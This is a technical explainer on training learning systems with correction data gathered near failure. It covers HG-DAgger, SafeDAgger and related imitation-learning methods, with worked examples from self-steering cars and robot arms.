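# Training on correction data that is gathered only near the edge of failure

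## What is correction data, and why does it come from near failure?

Correction data is the record of a person, or a program standing in for one, briefly taking control of a learning machine and doing the task correctly. Engineers collect it from robot arms, self-driving cars and, in a looser sense, language models, and they train the next version of the same system on it. Someone watching a mostly competent system tends to leave it alone until something is about to go wrong. The corrections therefore cluster around moments close to failure, and few of them cover the uneventful stretches that make up most of the system's operating time.

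### The vocabulary, with a car

Nearly all the terms can be explained with the example of a car that steers itself along a road while a human watches from behind the wheel. Occasionally, the car drifts from the centre of its lane.

The *state* is the car's distance from the lane centre, its heading, its speed and the shape of the road ahead at one instant. The *action* is the car's response, here a steering angle. A *policy* is the learned rule that maps what the system observes to an action. The human is the *overseer*.

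The simplest way to train a policy is to have it copy a skilled human driver. Each recorded drive is a *demonstration*, a list of states paired with the driver's actions, and *behavioural cloning* is supervised learning on those pairs. *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation* (Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues, 2020) gives the objective as minimising the average of ‖π(s) − a‖² over the recorded pairs (s, a), where π(s) is the policy's action in state s and a is the human's. States that the human never visited contribute nothing to that average.

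Good drivers stay near the centre of the road, so recordings of their driving contain few examples of getting back there. Around 1990 Pomerleau, in *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, described a small neural network that learned to steer a converted Chevrolet van from about five minutes of a person's driving. The network saw no examples of recovery, which it needed as soon as it strayed, so Pomerleau shifted and rotated each camera image in software. Each image yielded 14 extra pictures of the van in slightly wrong places, each paired with a steering direction that would bring it back. Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016), in *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, used much the same method with about 72 hours of recorded driving. Without examples of recovery, they wrote, "the car will slowly drift off the road".

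This problem is called *covariate shift*, which means that the states in the training data differ from the states the policy meets in use. The policy partly causes this difference. When the car is a few centimetres off centre, the view is slightly unfamiliar, so the steering is slightly worse, and the car moves further off to where the view is even less familiar. In *Expert Intervention Learning*, Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) report that behavioural cloning can need a number of demonstrations that grows with the square of the length of the task. If an expert instead labels the states that the learner itself reaches, as in the DAgger algorithm, the number of labels needed grows only in proportion to the length.

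Corrections are a natural way to get such labels. Let the car drift, and have the overseer show it the way back.

### One drive in four parts

Suppose the car has driven well for a few minutes and then starts to wander towards the edge. The overseer notices, takes the wheel, brings the car back and lets go.

| Part of the drive | Who steers | What the car does | What a full log holds |
|---|---|---|---|
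| Ordinary driving | Policy | Keeps near the lane centre | States and the policy's own actions |
| Pre-intervention segment | Policy | Drifts towards the edge | States and the policy's own actions, some of them mistakes |
| Intervention | Overseer | Returns to the centre | States and the overseer's actions |
| Control after handback | Policy | Keeps near the centre again | States and the policy's own actions |

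Only the intervention row contains correction data. In the other rows, the log records what the policy did, but nobody indicated what it should have done.

The rule that moves control from one row to the next is the *gate*. In HG-DAgger, a method that Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, tested on a real car with simulated obstacles, the human is the gate. They define a "permitted set" of states that the human judges safe, and a function g(s) that equals 0 inside the set and 1 outside it. The action that reaches the car is then

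g(s) · π_H(s) + (1 − g(s)) · π_N(s),

where π_H is the human's way of driving and π_N is the novice policy. The correction data consists of the pairs of observation and human action for which g(s) = 1. Those pairs join the training set, which starts out with ordinary demonstrations, and the method discards the policy's own driving. In the experiments the starting set held 10,000 labels from behavioural cloning, and each of five further rounds added about 2,000.

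The boundaries between the table's rows are less clear than they look. A log records when the overseer took the wheel but not when the trouble started, so whoever prepares the data has to choose the length of the pre-intervention segment. The end of an intervention is also blurry, because overseers hand back control when they expect things to go well. Operators in the system that Mandlekar and colleagues built moved the robot arm to a state from which the policy was likely to succeed, and then released it. Correction data from the road therefore probably includes some ordinary-looking states close to the lane centre, recorded in the last moments of interventions. The number of these states depends on how soon the overseer hands back control.

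The overseer's action may also be a poor one, for example when a driver has just had a fright. *ROVE* (2026), a study of humanoid robots, points out that earlier methods typically treat each intervention as an expert's best answer.

Interventions usually take up a small part of the time a system runs. Bojarski and colleagues scored their system in simulation by triggering a virtual intervention whenever the car was more than a metre off centre. They counted each intervention as six seconds, the time they assumed a human would need to retake control, re-centre the car and restart the self-steering, so a car with ten interventions in 600 seconds counts as 90% autonomous. In road tests, their car steered itself about 98% of the time on a typical drive in New Jersey, which corresponds to one intervention every five minutes if each is again counted as six seconds. Any correction data from such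 a drive would have to come from the remaining 2%.

### Why overseers step in late

The overseer could in principle supply the right action in every state, good or bad, but this would take a lot of work. Mandlekar and colleagues give the example of a 30-second robot task with 20 control steps a second. One attempt contains 600 states and a hundred attempts contain 60,000, and a person would have to work out what the arm should have done in each.

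The labels may be poor as well. Kelly and colleagues argue that people steer well because they feel the car respond, and that someone who only supplies steering angles while the novice drives gets no such feedback. If control switches rapidly between the two, the human perceives something like a lag in the steering wheel and begins to overcorrect. They therefore give the human uninterrupted control for a stretch, which in practice means waiting for a moment that warrants it. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, describes the general choice as a trade-off between coverage, safety and expert effort.

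An overseer who steps in only when needed has to decide when that is, and the standard is rarely perfection. In the model of supervision that Spencer and colleagues use, the human leaves the robot in charge as long as it is "good enough", even when it chooses actions the human would not have chosen. For example, most people would let a car sit 20 centimetres left of centre without reaching for the wheel. They start correcting only after the car has crossed some threshold further out.

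Lapses in attention can delay an intervention further. In *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance* (Ficarella, Maille and colleagues, 2026), twelve people supervised a simplified autopilot display for about 90 minutes and judged each significant change it made. Changes came 8 to 92 seconds apart, and people responded more slowly after longer gaps. A laboratory study of twelve people is weak evidence about motorway driving, and the review *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* discusses a critic who holds that such lapses are largely a product of laboratory design. But the review also reports that studies of automated driving have consistently found that drivers get worse at spotting critical events over time. If so, the remaining interventions may come later as a policy improves, because its overseer waits longer between them.

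Human reaction time also delays corrections. *Robot Learning on the Job* (Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues, 2022) introduces Sirius, a system in which a person monitors a robot arm and takes over when it struggles. The operator took about 2 seconds on average to respond to undesired behaviour, long enough for the robot to take about 15 more actions. Sirius therefore marks the 15 actions before each takeover as a separate class of data and weights them differently in training. The 2-second figure is rough because each task had only one operator, and the researchers say results could depend on that person's skill and tolerance for risk.

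Driving research has measured the delay more carefully, in a setting very close to the lane example. Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, put people in a simulator in which the automation steered around a bend and then began to drift without any alarm. They varied the severity of the drift between trials, measuring it by how long the car would take to leave the lane if nobody acted. For every extra second of that time, drivers took about 0.64 seconds longer to react and kept only the other 0.36 seconds as added safety margin. According to the fitted line, when a drift would reach the lane edge in 4.7 seconds, the average driver takes over after roughly 2.7 seconds, so more than half of the available time passes before the first correction.

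Drivers in the same experiment also made larger steering movements when they took over with less time remaining. The size of the movement followed a power law with an exponent of about −0.85, so halving the remaining time went with about 1.8 times as much steering. A mental task (listening for target letters in a stream of sounds) cut the remaining time by about a further tenth of a second. Real supervisors have more reason to be slow than these drivers, who were alert, had been told to keep the car on the road, and met a drift of some size in every trial.

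Drivers still take time to respond after an alarm. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews studies in which the car prompts the driver to take over. It cites an analysis of 520 cases with an average takeover time of 2.72 seconds, where the means of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The distributions usually have a long tail of slow responders. The alarms also do not always come early. In the road tests of *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios*, when the automation let the car leave its lane, one vehicle prompted the driver on average 0.56 seconds before it crossed the line, and another 0.47 seconds before.

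Lateness is partly deliberate, rather than only a human weakness that a better gate would cure. In *Learning from Mistakes*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) replaced the human with a rule-based expert program that has complete information about a simulated road, never tires and reacts almost instantly. They still set it to take over only when trouble is close: when a collision is due within one second, when the policy has failed to brake for half a second after the expert would have slowed down, or when the car has become stuck in dense traffic. The program then drives for 2.5 seconds. The training data contains no expert driving actions for the second before the takeover. They value such data because it supplies dangerous situations that a large collection of normal driving lacks. Liu and colleagues make a similar case for robots, calling the states around an intervention risk-sensitive and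 the data from them highly valuable.

Corrections come mostly from near failure because people are slow and easily bored, complete labelling costs too much, and engineers want corrections from that region. There are exceptions, since a nervous overseer will take control early, and the operators of Sirius could step in when they merely expected poor behaviour.

### Where such data now arises

Robotics researchers collect correction data during post-training, the further training of a model that already has broad skills. In *Learning while Deploying*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a fleet of 16 two-armed robots on eight tasks, including restocking groceries and brewing tea, and used the robots' own attempts and occasional human interventions to improve one shared policy. In driving, *Improving While Deployed* (2026) uses 11,162 takeovers from supervised cars in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai,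 each saved as a clip that runs from 30 seconds before the intervention to 30 seconds after it. The closest equivalent for language models is red-teaming, which means attacking a model with prompts meant to draw out harmful answers. *GPT-Red* (2026) trains an attacking model and a defending model against each other, and the defender is rewarded for refusing or answering safely.

These terms fit red-teaming only loosely. The state is the conversation so far and the action is the reply, but no one takes over from the model to demonstrate a reply, and in this example a score is used instead. The examples are still gathered at or near failure, because an attacker searches for prompts on which the model fails or nearly fails. Most people who use a language model never write such prompts.

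If all of a policy's new training data comes from near failure, its behavior in ordinary states could get worse. In the car example, the overseer's corrections begin near the edge of the lane, often with a firm turn of the wheel, and stop soon after the car is back in the middle. The next version of the policy will spend almost all of its time in the middle. It may drive there exactly as before, it may steer firmly where a light touch was right, or it may lose some of its old skill because nothing in the new data reinforces it.

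## What exactly is skewed, and how does the skew mislead a learner?

Correction data can misrepresent ordinary operation in the states it covers, the actions it records and the people who supplied it. How much this harms a learner depends on the kind of model and on whether the data contains any ordinary states.

### Which states enter the data

Suppose the deployed team, meaning the policy together with the overseer who can take over from it, visits state s with frequency d(s). Let g(s) be the chance that the overseer has control in that state. A correction enters the log only when the team is in s and the overseer has control, so the share of the correction data that comes from s is

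p(s) = d(s) · g(s) / G,

where G is the sum of d(s) · g(s) over all states, or simply the share of the time that the overseer is driving. Correction data over-represents a state by a factor of g(s)/G. With invented numbers for the self-steering car, this gives:

| Distance from lane centre | Share of all driving, d | Chance that the overseer has control, g | Share of correction data, p |
|---|---|---|---|
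| Under 0.3 m | 95% | 0.1% | 5% |
| 0.3 to 0.8 m | 4% | 25% | 50% |
| Over 0.8 m | 1% | 90% | 45% |

The overseer in this example drives 2% of the time, about as much as in the New Jersey road tests. Nearly all the driving happens close to the centre, but only a twentieth of the correction data comes from there. That twentieth exists only because overseers hold the wheel for a moment after the car returns to the centre. Under the strict gate that Kelly and colleagues define for HG-DAgger, g is 0 throughout the permitted set, so the first row would supply no data.

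The frequency d(s) depends on both the policy and its overseers, because overseers change where the system goes next. If a person rescues a robot halfway through a long task, the later stages start from a state that the policy might never have reached alone. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *RaC*, therefore end each practice run as soon as the intervention is over. *Robotic Data Inoculation* (2026) points to a similar drift during the intervention itself, when the robot may quickly leave the states that its policy tends to reach.

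Writing g as a function of the current state is a simplification. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) had eight people supervise a simulated robot arm on three tasks while it learned, and recorded about 200,000 time steps. People tended to step in after the robot had made little recent progress. They did not seem to be reacting to bad actions, since a learned estimate of each action's value was nearly identical for the robot's actions at the moment of takeover and its actions elsewhere. On this account, the chance of intervening depends on the last several states and actions, and g(s) is an average over the different ways of arriving at s. Recent progress explains only part of the timing, though. A model based on it identified 61% of the intervention steps in held-out data, but fewer than one in five of the steps it flagged were real interventions.

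The stakes matter too. Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, model an overseer who compares their own intended action a with the action a′ that they expect from the robot, and who takes over with probability

Φ(Q(s, a) − E[Q(s, a′)] − c).

Here Q measures how well things turn out after an action, E is an average over what the robot might do, c is the effort of intervening, and Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which turns the result into a number between 0 and 1. Their example is a robot moving fast towards a jar at the edge of a worktop. People are more likely to step in if the jar is glass than if it is plastic. Correction data will therefore be skewed towards serious failures, and a policy that only wastes time or sits slightly off centre will draw few corrections. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) likewise notes that a supervisor may be very strict in safety-critical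 states and much less strict elsewhere.

Engineers then filter what the overseers recorded. Tang and Zhi (2026), in *AutoIntervene*, keep intervention segments only from runs that ended in success. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), a study of 96 robots, does the same and also filters out hesitant or abrupt movements around the switch to human control. Both filters are sensible, but they remove the failures that even the human could not rescue, so the data has few examples of these failures as well as few of routine operation.

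### Which actions, and whose

An overseer who takes the wheel near the edge of a lane will mostly steer hard or brake. A log of these takeovers therefore contains far more hard steering and braking than a normal drive, just as a set of red-team examples contains far more refusals than a normal day of conversations.

Some useful actions are scarce even among interventions. Hu and colleagues distinguish between backing the robot up to a familiar earlier position and pushing the task forward from wherever it has gone wrong. In their HG-DAgger-style data, people mostly pushed forward. Backing up is also rare in ordinary demonstrations. It appeared in only 3.68% of episodes in a 1% sample of DROID, a widely used collection of robot data. Hu and colleagues told their operators to back up first, then complete the step, then end the run. The resulting policies outperformed those trained with the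 same objective on HG-DAgger-style interventions, so the data itself made a difference. However, part of the gain came from ending the runs early rather than from the new mix of actions.

Corrections can also be worse than demonstrations by the same sort of people. Teegavarapu and colleagues estimated how long the robot would need to reach its goal after each human action, compared with the best available action. On average, it would need 3.16 times as long after corrections and 1.91 times as long after demonstrations, and about 30% of takeovers left the robot further from its goal. These figures rest on a learned estimate of value, which may undervalue a workable plan that the reference policy never uses. Still, it isn't surprising that someone who has just grabbed the controls of a stuck robot performs worse than someone who planned the whole movement.

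Overseers also differ in when they step in. Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, showed 27 people identical recordings of a simulated robot exploring tunnels and let each person step in once per recording. Novices stepped in significantly earlier than people with intermediate or substantial experience, who gave the robot more time to recover on its own. Only five people were in the most experienced group, and the tunnel affected the timing more than expertise did. But if the pattern holds, a novice's corrections will start from milder trouble than an expert's, even with the same robot.

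Pooling the data doesn't necessarily average out these habits, because overseers rarely get a random sample of situations. De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021) make this point in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* about child-abuse hotlines, where staff on night or weekend shifts may handle very different calls from their colleagues. If one nervous safety driver always works nights, a policy trained on everyone's corrections could learn to brake early in the dark, and nothing in the data would separate the driver's effect from that of darkness.

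### Steering too hard: a worked example

The skew in states can mislead a learner even if every recorded action is perfect. Suppose a car is x metres to the right of the lane centre, and negative steering values, in arbitrary units, turn it left. Within half a metre of the centre, the expert steers at −0.2x. Further right, the expert steers at −(0.1 + (x − 0.5)), so each extra metre adds five times as much steering as near the centre.

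Suppose the overseer takes control only far from the centre, and the log contains three corrections: −0.4 at 0.8 m, −0.6 at 1.0 m and −0.8 at 1.2 m. The learner is a straight line through the origin, so its steering is a slope times x. Least squares sets the slope to the sum of x times the steering, divided by the sum of x², which is −1.88/3.08, or about −0.61. The line fits well at 1.0 m. But at 0.2 m, where the car spends far more of its time, the learner steers −0.12, three times as hard as the expert's −0.04.

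Adding ordinary driving does not fully correct the slope. If three expert actions at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 m are each counted 19 times, ordinary points make up 95% of the data and the slope becomes −2.412/5.74, or about −0.42. The steering is still twice as strong as it should be at 0.2 m, and it is now 30% too weak at 1.0 m, where weak steering is dangerous. The three corrections affect the slope so much because least squares weights each point by x² when it fits a line like this one. Their x² values add up to 3.08, compared with 2.66 for all 57 ordinary points.

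No choice of weights can fix this, because the expert's rule changes slope at half a metre and the learner can only fit a straight line. Giving ordinary data more weight only moves the error outwards.

A more flexible model has a different problem. If the straight line no longer has to pass through the origin, it can fit all three corrections exactly, with steering equal to 0.4 − x. At 0.2 m this gives +0.2, so the car steers away from the centre, five times as hard as the expert would steer towards it. The car would tend to settle about 0.4 m to the right, even though the model has zero error on its training data. (Corrections from both sides of the road would prevent this particular mistake, because they would pull the line back through the origin.)

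| Model | Training data | Steering at 0.2 m (expert: −0.04) | Steering at 1.0 m (expert: −0.60) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line through the origin | Corrections only | −0.12 | −0.61 |
| Line through the origin | Corrections and 19-fold ordinary points | −0.08 | −0.42 |
| Any straight line | Corrections only | +0.20 | −0.60 |
| Two lines that meet at 0.5 m | Both regions | −0.04 | −0.60 |

In the last row, a model that can bend in the right place reproduces the expert everywhere when it is trained on data from both regions. When trained on corrections alone, the same model has to extrapolate near the centre, and its steering there depends on its architecture and initial weights.

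### Braking too often: a second example

The skew in actions misleads a learner by distorting probabilities. Suppose braking is right in 1% of moments on the road but in 50% of moments in the correction data. Suppose also that a pedestrian is standing near the kerb in 52% of the moments that call for braking and in 10% of the moments that don't.

In 10,000 moments of real driving, 100 require braking, and 52 of those include a pedestrian near the kerb. Of the 9,900 moments that don't require braking, 990 include one. When a pedestrian is near the kerb, the chance that the car should brake is therefore 52 in 1,042, or about 5%. A training set of 10,000 moments split evenly between braking and non-braking contains 2,600 braking moments with a pedestrian and 500 non-braking ones. A model that fits this data well will put the chance that the car should brake in the same scene at 2,600 in 3,100,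 or about 84%.

In general, the change in the mix multiplies the odds of braking by 99. If the policy brakes whenever its score is above one half, it will brake in every scene where the true chance is above 1%. A language model could over-refuse for the same reason if refusals made up half of its training data.

Engineers sometimes produce this distortion on purpose. *Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* (2026) shows, using logistic regression as an example, that giving the rare class more weight in training is equivalent to adding randomly drawn copies to both classes until they balance. This can help a model detect rare cases, but its scores are then no longer realistic probabilities.

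In principle, the skew is easy to correct by dividing the odds by 99. This assumes that, given the right answer, the features of a scene are distributed in training as they are in use. For example, pedestrians have to be as common among the non-braking moments in the log as they are among non-braking moments on the road.

Selecting hard cases breaks that assumption. Suppose the overseer takes over whenever a pedestrian gets close to the kerb, and often finds that there was no need to brake. Pedestrians might then appear in 52% of the non-braking examples, the same share as in the braking examples. A pedestrian's presence doesn't help predict braking in this data, so the model gives the scene a score of 50%, the same as for an empty pavement. An engineer who divides the odds by 99 will get 1%, a fifth of the true figure, and the car will brake too little. Correcting for the mix of actions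 is safe only if the non-braking examples are typical, and in correction data they probably aren't.

### When the skew is harmless, and when weights can repair it

The skew in states does little harm if the model can represent the overseer's rule wherever it will operate and the data covers those states. How often a state appears does not change which action is right for it, so such a model can fit one region without fitting another worse, although it will be less precise where coverage is thin. This also assumes that the system records what the overseer reacts to. If drivers respond to the feel of the car but the log holds only camera images, the same image may call for different actions, and the corrections will show only some of them.

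If the model is too simple, *importance weighting* can at least put the errors where they matter least. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, state the identity behind it. If examples come from distribution p but the distribution of interest is q, then multiplying each example's loss by q(s)/p(s) gives the right average:

E_p[(q(s)/p(s)) · f(s)] = E_q[f(s)].

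For correction data, p(s) is proportional to d(s) · g(s). If the target is ordinary operation, with frequency d(s), the weight is proportional to 1/g(s). In the earlier table, a correction recorded near the centre would get a weight of 1,000, one from the middle band a weight of 4, and one from the edge a weight of about 1.1.

The method can be fragile. Out of 2,000 corrections, about 95 would come from near the centre, and they would carry 95% of the total weight. Those corrections would come from moments when an overseer was just about to let go of the wheel, which may not closely resemble quiet driving. *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* (2026) reduces this instability by estimating the weights from a compact learned description of each input. Its method had the best average accuracy of four variants across six datasets, but its guarantees hold only if the description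 keeps all the relevant information.

Importance weighting cannot help where g(s) = 0, because the weight would be infinite and there is no example to apply it to. This is normal for ordinary states, which are by definition the states in which nobody would step in. Covering them requires either data from elsewhere or an assumption about how the overseer would have acted.

The target also moves. After retraining, the policy visits different states, and nobody knows how often until it has driven for a while.

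### Why weights can fade in large neural networks

In the steering example, weights made a difference because the line couldn't fit every point, but large neural networks often can. Byrd and Lipton trained networks to tell cats from dogs, with weights ranging from 256 to 1 in favour of one class to 256 to 1 in favour of the other. The weights had a clear effect early on, but after enough training, the share of pictures that a network classified as dogs had no clear relation to its weights.

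Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, proved a version of this for squared error, the same loss as in the steering example. (ERM, empirical risk minimisation, is ordinary unweighted training.) Take a linear model with more parameters than training examples. Each training step changes its parameters by a weighted sum of the training inputs, so the total change is also a weighted sum of those inputs. If the inputs are linearly independent, only one such change makes the model fit every example. Reweighting the examples therefore affects the path and speed of training, but not the final parameters. They extended the result to very wide networks, and found that regularisation (a penalty on large parameters) doesn't help unless it is strong enough to make the fit to the training data noticeably worse.

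The same argument applies to ordinary states. In the linear case, retraining on corrections cannot change the output for an input that shares no features with them, but it can change the output a lot for an input that shares many. The middle of a lane looks much like the edge, so a policy that learns to steer firmly at the edge might well start to steer differently in the middle. Mandlekar and colleagues similarly warn that if the next round of training leaves out a robot policy's own samples, the policy's behaviour can change substantially and it may start to fail in new places.

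Weights can still matter in large models, because real training often stops early. Byrd and Lipton also weighted the training of BERT, a language model that people typically fine-tune for three or four passes through the data. With the more extreme weights, its predictions took over 100 passes to settle. The weights therefore probably affect a short fine-tuning run, but the size of the effect depends on when training stops, which makes a suitable weight hard to choose in advance. Strong L2 regularisation also restored some of the weights' effect. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) finds that, for classifiers, weights work better with losses that shrink more slowly than the usual ones as the model grows more confident.

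Changing the data is more dependable, though it has drawbacks. Byrd and Lipton found that removing examples of one class shifted the predictions even in networks where weighting the examples had no effect. But *Thumb on the Scale* (2025), which studies retraining only the last layer of a network, finds that discarding examples from the larger class can give much higher error than weighting does, especially if the model has many parameters relative to the amount of data. Repeating the scarce examples keeps all the data. Li, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Upsample or Upweight?*, prove that repetition and weighting are equivalent if every training step uses all the data. With the small random batches used in practice, repetition gives steadier steps and faster learning, but a higher risk of overfitting. Neither repetition nor weighting creates ordinary states that are missing from the data.

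### The same problem in courts and social services

Researchers who study human decisions call this gap *selective labels*. Past decisions determine which labels exist. For example, if a judge keeps a defendant in jail before trial, nobody finds out what the defendant would have done if released.

De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, describe the consequence in terms of probabilities. Let X be the recorded facts of a case, Y the outcome, and D = 1 a decision that lets the outcome be observed. A model trained on known outcomes learns P(Y | X, D = 1), but its users want P(Y | X). The usual repair is to weight each case by 1/P(D = 1 | X), which corresponds to 1/g(s) for the car. This requires every case to have some chance of a label, a condition statisticians call *positivity*. Positivity fails if experts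 always decide a certain kind of case the same way. In New Hampshire, for example, people arrested for murder may be ineligible for release before trial.

In both settings, the labels are missing where experts find the decision easy. Court records lack the outcome in those cases, whereas only the overseer's action is missing from a driving log. The log still records how the policy steered and that the car stayed in its lane, which is some evidence that the steering was acceptable.

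The 2018 paper tested the problem on calls to a child-maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, using the first referral for each of 47,305 children. The records showed whether a child was later placed outside the home only for calls that staff had decided to investigate. A model trained on the investigated calls also gave fairly low risk scores to the calls that staff had confidently dismissed, so it seems to have extrapolated reasonably well on the real data. The researchers then altered the labels to imitate staff who investigate at the slightest suspicion. The model trained on these labels did not generalise to the confidently dismissed calls, and a test on labelled cases alone did not reveal the failure. A test set made only of held-out corrections would have the same weakness.

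De-Arteaga and colleagues filled the gap with the experts' own decisions. If staff had less than a 5% chance of investigating a kind of call, the model treated such calls as low risk. For a car, this would mean treating the policy's driving as correct wherever overseers almost never step in. The method assumes that experts are right when they are consistent, but the 2021 paper warns that experts may agree because they share a mistake or a bias, which the data alone cannot rule out. The assumption is even weaker for cars, because an overseer may leave the wheel alone when the driving is only good enough.

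## How do DAgger and its variants decide which states get labelled?

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) introduced DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", in which an expert labels every state that the policy visits. This is the most direct way to cover ordinary states. Most later methods save effort by labelling far fewer states, and they differ in which ones they skip.

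### DAgger, step by step

DAgger works in rounds:

1. An expert does the task, and a first policy learns from the recording by behavioural cloning.
2. The policy runs, and the system records every state it reaches.
3. The expert supplies the right action for each of those states.
4. The new pairs join all the earlier ones, and the next policy trains on the whole collection.
5. After several rounds of steps 2 to 4, the engineers keep whichever policy does best on validation data.

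The expert's answers in step 3 are recorded as labels but don't control the car. If the car is drifting towards the edge, it keeps drifting while the expert notes that it should turn left, so the data includes the states that the policy's own mistakes lead to. In a more general version, the expert also drives at each step with probability β, which falls towards zero over the rounds.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a kart-racing game, with a person as the expert. Policies cloned from the person's laps did not improve with more data, because the laps were all very similar and contained few recoveries. After five rounds of DAgger, each adding about 1,000 labelled images, the kart almost never fell off the track, and after 15 rounds it never did.

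They also tested DAgger on a version of Super Mario Bros., where the expert was a planning program. The cloned policy often got stuck against obstacles, because the expert always jumped from further back and so never showed how to get free. DAgger fixed this, but when the policy alone controlled Mario from the second round on, the early rounds probably produced many near-identical examples of Mario stuck in one place. Letting the expert play part of the time worked slightly better, with an average distance of 3,030 against 2,980 on stages about 4,250 long. So even a method that labels every state visited can collect too much data from failures if the policy fails often.

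### Why the errors grow more slowly

Let T be the number of steps in the task, and let each step cost between 0 and 1. J(π) is the expected total cost of policy π, and π* is the expert. Suppose a cloned policy disagrees with the expert in a fraction ε of the states that the *expert* visits. Then

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε.

The square appears because the policy can make its first mistake at any of T steps, and that mistake can lead to unfamiliar states where the policy is wrong for all the remaining steps, up to nearly T of them.

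If ε instead measures disagreement in the states that the *policy* visits, the bound becomes

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε.

Here u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. We can prove the bound by starting with the expert doing the whole task and giving the steps to the policy one at a time, from the beginning. Each change affects the total cost only if the policy and the expert disagree at that step, and then it adds at most u. Adding up the T changes gives uTε.

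For a robot task of T = 600 steps and one disagreement per thousand states, the cloning bound on extra cost is 360. If the expert can undo any mistake at a cost of u = 5, the other bound is 3. But if a mistake is permanent, such as dropping a glass, u can be as large as T, and the advantage disappears.

According to DAgger's theorem, at least one of its policies meets the linear bound, plus a constant, after a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT. The ε in that bound is the average error of the best single policy on all the states collected so far. Each policy's mistakes become training data for the next, so the policies cannot keep doing badly on their own states while some single policy fits the whole collection well. This argument requires a type of policy that can fit the collection, and the proof assumes a strongly convex loss, which deep neural networks don't generally have.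 For modern robot policies, the theorem is therefore better evidence about what data to collect than about how well a policy will perform.

### What goes wrong when only interventions get labels

The linear bound needs a low error across *all* the states that the policy visits. If a gate flags a fraction q of them, the total error is

(1 − q) · ε_ordinary + q · ε_flagged.

Labels from interventions directly reduce only the last term, so a policy can improve on every state in its correction data and still get worse overall. Suppose the gate flags 2% of states, and the policy disagrees with the expert in 30% of those and 1% of the rest. Its total error is 1.58%. Perfect corrections would bring this down to 0.98%, but if retraining also raised the error in ordinary states from 1% to 2%, the total would rise to 1.96%. These invented figures overstate the harm if mistakes in the middle of the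 lane matter less than mistakes at the edge.

Ablett, Marić and Kelly (2020) write in *Fighting Failures with FIRE* that learning from interventions is not, strictly speaking, DAgger, because the expert relabels only the states where failure seems likely and then adds data on how to recover.

### A human as the gate

HG-DAgger accepts this gap in return for better labels. Everything inside the human's permitted set goes unlabelled, along with any danger that the human fails to notice. (Mandlekar and colleagues later compared it with a method that keeps the policy's own actions, which HG-DAgger discards.)

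Coverage of ordinary states therefore comes from the 10,000 demonstration labels collected before the first intervention. Kelly and colleagues intended the demonstrations to show the normal path and the corrections to show how to get back to it. After five rounds, corrections made up nearly half of the training set. The last round supplied fewer than the usual 2,000 labels because the policy had become good at avoiding states that needed intervention.

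In Kelly and colleagues' simulator, HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily than DAgger, whose performance became unstable in later rounds as the novice drove more. They suspect that the human's labels got worse as the controls seemed to lag. On the real test car, the HG-DAgger policy had no collisions or road departures in 5,000 samples. The DAgger policy had one of each, and the cloned policy had one collision and six departures. They caution that this is too little data for firm statistical conclusions.

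They also used disagreement within a group of neural networks to estimate which states were safe. In simulation, the trained policy collided about 12 times as often per metre when it started outside the estimated safe region as when it started inside. The policy was evidently still competent in familiar states, though the comparison doesn't show whether the corrections had improved or worsened it there.

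### Early automatic gates

A human gate requires someone to watch all the time. Between 2016 and 2021, researchers tried to replace the watching with a measurement.

SafeDAgger collects labels only for states where it predicts that the policy will disagree with the expert. In *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Zhang and Cho (2016) trained a classifier to predict whether the policy's steering would differ from the expert's by more than a threshold. If the classifier predicts that it will, the expert drives and labels the state; otherwise, the policy drives and the algorithm drops the state. At the chosen threshold, about 78% of the initial training examples counted as safe. The classifier seemed to react mainly to other cars and sharp bends, so the dropped states probably showed mostly clear, fairly straight road.

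The SafeDAgger experiment is a useful test of the skew toward hard states because SafeDAgger and DAgger added the same number of new examples in each of three rounds (30,000, 30,000 and 10,000). SafeDAgger chose hard states, while DAgger sampled at random from all the states the policy had visited. After the third round, the SafeDAgger policy completed its test laps in a racing simulator perfectly, and it had improved much faster than the DAgger policy. Its average steering error over all the states in which it drove also fell faster. Concentrating on hard states seems to have helped here, but both methods kept the original demonstrations, and the expert was a program that did not get tired or misjudge bends.

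Zhang and Cho argue that their method inherits much of DAgger's guarantee if the threshold rises gradually until the policy always drives. But the guarantee would require labels for the states the algorithm skips. The algorithm labels only states above the threshold, so it would have none left to label once the policy always drives.

SafeDAgger also tended to switch control quickly back and forth between the policy and the expert. *LazyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) uses the same predicted disagreement to start an intervention but a different test to end it. While the expert is in control, the system compares the expert's actual action with the policy's proposal, and it returns control only when the difference falls below a second, lower threshold. This cut the number of switches by an average of 60% across three simulated tasks. LazyDAgger skips much the same states as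 SafeDAgger before the expert takes over, but its longer interventions record more of the recovery. It also adds random noise to the expert's actions so that the data covers a wider range of states around those where the policy has trouble.

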